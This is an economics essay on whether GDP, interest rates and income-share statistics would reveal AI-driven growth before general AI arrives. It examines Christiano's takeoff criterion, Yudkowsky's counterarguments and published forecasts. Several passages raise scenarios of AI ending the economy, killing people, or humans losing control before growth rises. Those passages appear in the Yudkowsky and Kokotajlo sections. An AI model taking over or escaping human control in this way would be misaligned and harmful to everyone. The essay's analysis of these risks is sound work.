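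Syverson's test is easy to repeat for AI. If the economy had really grown by 5% a year for the past three years while the official figures showed 2.5%, statisticians would now be missing about $2.3 trillion of output a year. AI's total value to American consumers is about a twelfth of that, on the latest estimate, and Nvidia's missing income is even smaller.

GDP figures could miss a more modest acceleration. The chip-design gap is worth about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, and free AI tools perhaps another 0.2 if GDP is extended to benefits it was never meant to measure. Unrecorded investment in reorganisation and missed improvements in AI could add a few tenths more. It is therefore quite plausible that true growth is half a point above the official rate, and a full point is possible. In an economy with measured productivity growth of a little over 2%, a gap of that size is enough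 to change the conclusion about whether AI has begun to matter, but too small to hide explosive growth.

Under Trammell's argument, a larger change could occur without showing up in GDP, and no correction to the data would reveal it as faster growth. To detect it, economists would have to track particular things people want, as Nordhaus did with light, and measure how many hours of work it takes to get them.

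## Whether growth would rise before general AI arrives

Growth of about 2% a year is compatible with weak AI, or with powerful AI that few firms use. In the second case, general AI could arrive before GDP showed anything unusual. Since before ChatGPT, AI safety researchers have debated whether growth would rise first, because governments would get warning of general AI from a boom caused by weaker AI.

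### Christiano's doubling criterion

In his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which is growth of 2.8% a year.

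Christiano argues that, because of competition, growth would rise before an AI that transforms the world arrives. If a company can raise the money to train such an AI, another could have trained a weaker one six months earlier for half the money and earned enormous profits in the meantime. The weaker AI would be almost as useful, so it would raise growth, perhaps to 50% a year, before its successors raised it to 100%. He expects the gap between the weaker AI and the transformative one to last years rather than months.

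Human evolution looks like a counterexample to the idea that AI's usefulness will rise smoothly, since chimpanzees have similar brains to ours but no technology. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused ability. He argues that AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would find such changes early. His reply is a good reason not to rely on the chimpanzee comparison, but it is not evidence that the rise will be smooth.

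Old estimates of world output contain at least one near exception to his pattern. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, notes that output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. Kokotajlo does not count this as an exception, because output had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period and then fallen.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that even gradual progress in AI could show up suddenly in GDP, because AI starts as such a small part of the economy. A reply to that post, evidently by Christiano, tests the criterion with a simple model in which total output is the sum of AI output, which triples every year, and human output, which grows by 3% a year.

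| Year | AI's share of total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before AI matches human output | 4% | 6% |
| Two years before | 11% | 11% |
| One year before | 26% | 24% |
| AI matches human output | 50% | 53% |
| One year after | 74% | 102% |

Total output more than doubles over the four years before AI matches human output, then doubles again in the next year, so the criterion holds. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced half as much as people. Total output would have risen by only two thirds in the preceding four years, so the criterion would fail.

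The reply lists several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than this sum implies, including shortages of capital and the extra output that people and AI produce by working together. Even so, its author raises his estimate of the chance that the criterion fails from 30% to 40–50%.

The calculation also assumes that AI can replace people at any kind of work and is limited at first only by scarcity. A four-year doubling could therefore come after general AI exists, while the world is still building enough computers and robots to run it.

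The earlier formulas for free tasks are more informative about AI short of human level. Suppose AI makes some tasks free within four years and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling output requires those tasks to account for 29% of spending if all the freed workers and capital move to other tasks, and 50% if none do. With an elasticity of 0.3, the figures are 38% and 80%. Cognitive work accounts for about a third of spending in the United States, and presumably less in the world as a whole. AI that is not general could therefore double output in four years only if firms everywhere handed over nearly all cognitive work in that time and the people they displaced found other work just as quickly.

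### Why GDP might not move first

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expected world output to stay on trend until a very capable AI abruptly ended the economy.

His economic argument is that rules often limit growth more than a lack of technology does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour would save almost no time, because most of the delay comes after the design. Governments could raise output enormously by opening borders and allowing more housebuilding, but they choose not to, and he expects them to stop AI from building houses too. Even perfect machine translation would remove only the language barriers to trade and migration.

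Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI with 95% of the necessary technology would have even a tenth of the effect. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction that shrinks by 0.1% per generation almost dies out, while one that grows by 0.1% per generation becomes about 22,000 times larger.

The comparison weakens Christiano's view less than it seems to, because feedback can speed up progress a lot before it is strong enough to cause an explosion. In the software research loop described earlier, one initial doubling leads to ten in total if each doubling yields another 0.9. AI companies would therefore probably see very rapid progress before an explosion, but that progress need not show up in GDP. If AI did the work of five million researchers, each worth $200,000 a year, that work would be worth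 $1 trillion a year, or about 1% of world output, even if it transformed AI research.

The criterion also requires, as Yudkowsky points out, an AI general enough to double the world economy, followed by four years in which nobody builds a much better one. Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy gives a median of only three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. If firms took five years to put the first kind to use, the second would exist before the first had its full effect on output.

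Kokotajlo adds other causes of delay in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Companies have to design products, test them and build factories, often in competition with established firms. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market. The first human-level AI might cost $10,000 an hour to run, which would suit a government with a few vital decisions to make but not a surveying firm whose workers each produce $50 of value an hour.

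The cost of running AI may be a short-lived obstacle. The effective price of AI at a given level of capability has recently fallen by about 94% a year. At that rate, a $10,000 cost would drop below $50 in less than two years. Factories and regulations are likely to cause longer delays.

Kokotajlo mainly worries that people could lose control of AI before growth accelerates. He points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, long before world growth picked up around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this parallel and accepts that growth might accelerate first. His argument still shows that ordinary GDP growth is poor evidence that AI is still weak.

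### The record since 2021

AI has improved much faster than output has grown. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while American productivity growth has only returned to about its long-run average. Yudkowsky's view and Christiano's both predict this, Christiano's because growth in the table is only 6% three years before AI matches human output. American AI output was less than 1% of GDP in 2025, so the economy would not yet have reached the table's first row.

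Many people already use AI in offices, but the gains have stayed small, mostly because AI does only part of each job and people have to check its work. Yudkowsky emphasised regulation, which fits hospitals and housebuilding better than offices, where regulators have not kept AI out.

The reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* suggests watching how large annual AI revenue gets before AI transforms the economy. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars, the criterion will very probably hold. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer will depend on how one values investment in AI. American AI output was worth about $250 billion in 2025, after growing by 145% in a year. Growth of less than threefold a year is slow enough for the criterion to hold in the simple sum, and five more years at the 2025 pace would take output to about $22 trillion. However, that would be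 an almost 90-fold increase.

Growth seems quite likely to rise by up to about one percentage point before general AI arrives, because AI may already be adding a few tenths of a point. Growth of 19% a year before then seems unlikely, because firms would have to adopt AI far faster than they have so far.

### Forecasts and the people who make them

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). The low forecasts come mainly from academic economists and the OECD, and Goldman Sachs's falls in between. The highest come from people who expect AI to do nearly all work, including research.

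Some of these numbers are not comparable. Shenk describes the difference between Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71% and Korinek's scenario of 18% annual growth as 25-fold. But Acemoglu's figure is a gain in productivity over ten years, while Korinek's is growth in GDP in a single year. AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year in Acemoglu's estimate and roughly 16 in Korinek's scenario, a difference of more than 200-fold. Acemoglu is also forecasting the effect of AI that leaves most work to people, whereas Korinek's scenario describes what would happen if AI came to do all of it.

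According to Shenk, forecasters disagree because they make different assumptions about whether AI will master tasks that lack a clear measure of success, whether regulation and inertia will hold back its use, and whether it can automate research. In May 2026 he judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, because adoption was below 10% in most sectors and scientific productivity had not risen. He added that the high forecasts are about later years, so early data cannot refute them.

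Shenk proposes testing the first assumption with wages. If copywriters' pay falls while teachers, nurses and tradespeople remain valuable, he would count that as support for Acemoglu. But in the extreme 2030 scenario, Korinek and colleagues find that wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% below their path without AI, and wages in all other occupations 34% above it. A widening pay gap between copywriters and electricians could therefore accompany growth of 15% a year. Shenk's other indicators seem more useful, especially whether AI spreads through health care and whether research produces more per dollar.

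Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, and fed the answers into their model. They did not ask for growth forecasts, which few people could give.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 44% | 59% |
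| Use of AI on those tasks | 22% | 40% | 61% |
| Gain per use, in logarithms | 0.09 | 0.44 | 1.02 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 25% | 47% | 65% |

With the median answers, the model's results are close to those of the substantial scenario, in which AI raises GDP by about 8% by 2030. The public expects AI to reach more tasks than that scenario assumes, but to work alongside people more often.

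Expectations varied widely around these medians. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time. Multiplying the first three answers by labour's 60% share of income gives a TFP gain of 0.2% with lower-quartile answers and 22% with upper-quartile answers. The survey is useful evidence of what the public expects but weak evidence of what will happen. Some answers suggest that people know little about current AI. For example, only 24% thought it could already build and maintain a working software product.

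### What interest rates should show

Investors lose money if they misjudge growth, so long-term interest rates might reveal what they expect. Somebody who expects to be twice as rich in four years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If most people expect this, lenders can charge more. In economists' standard model of saving,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption per person

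The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 19% gives 20%.

The return on a long-term bond reflects the average of these rates over many years. Suppose a government promises to pay $100, plus inflation, in 30 years. Investors who expect 2% growth throughout will pay about $41 for the promise, which gives them a return of 3% a year above inflation. If they are certain that growth will be 19% in four of those years, they will pay only $21, for a return of 5.3%. But if they think the boom has a one-in-ten chance, they will pay $39, and the return rises only to 3.2%. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. Low rates therefore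 suggest that investors are not confident of a boom, though they may still think one is possible.

The test also assumes that savers expect to share in the growth. In the extreme 2030 scenario, capital income is 81% above its path without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5% above, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers who expected this might save more, which would push interest rates down. In that scenario, the return on capital after depreciation rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%, even though the economy grows by 15%. But the model does not calculate how much households would choose to save, so it is a weak guide to how far interest rates would rise.

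High interest rates would be ambiguous too. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres can push rates up even if the data centres turn out to be a poor investment. People who expected AI to kill them would see little point in saving, so Yudkowsky's forecast implies high rates without a boom. Investors may also be wrong about AI.

### Nordhaus's tests

In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus looked at economic statistics for signs that growth would soon accelerate. Trammell explained the reasoning in an interview with Epoch AI. If machines can do everything people do and keep multiplying, their owners must receive a growing share of income. Trammell considers this the most robust sign. Nordhaus found that this and other indicators were about as flat as ever, and concluded that an acceleration was not near. Trammell later updated the data, added a few similar indicators and found the same.

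More recent figures are less uniform. The table gives American readings for four signs of this kind.

| Expected before an acceleration | Latest reading |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income rises | Workers' share fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous cycle but close to the average since 1947 |
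| Computers' share of income rises | 3.0%, down from 4.3% in 2000, in data that miss most recent AI spending |
| Chip production needs less human work | About half of chip revenue still goes to labour, with no clear trend |

Only the first sign, labour's share of income, is at a record low, and its decline began long before generative AI. AI's likely effect on it is also hard to detect unless the effect is large. Labour's share falls by 0.6 percentage points by 2030 in the modest scenario, which ordinary fluctuations could hide, and by almost 15 points in the extreme one, which would be obvious.

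Growth could accelerate even if capital's share of income stayed flat. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth can explode while capital's long-run share is only about 36%. Capital's share has to approach 100% only if machines can replace people in everything that matters for output, so a rising share is a more reliable sign of acceleration from general AI than from AI short of it.

Trammell warns that all these signs could come late if AI transforms software research before it reaches the rest of the economy. He therefore proposes the fourth sign in the table as an earlier one. It is a product's total capital share, meaning the fraction of spending on the product that goes to capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose a surveying firm takes in $1 million and pays $600,000 to its workers, $200,000 to its owners and $200,000 to suppliers. If half of the suppliers' money ultimately goes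 to capital, the total capital share of a survey is 30%. A share of 100% would mean that the economy could keep making the product without any human work.

If chips approached that point, machines could expand the supply of computing on their own, and growth elsewhere might follow. Trammell found no trend in this share for most products, and for semiconductors it has stayed at about one half. But detailed American figures for chips appear only every five years, so a change that began with the AI boom could go unnoticed for some time.
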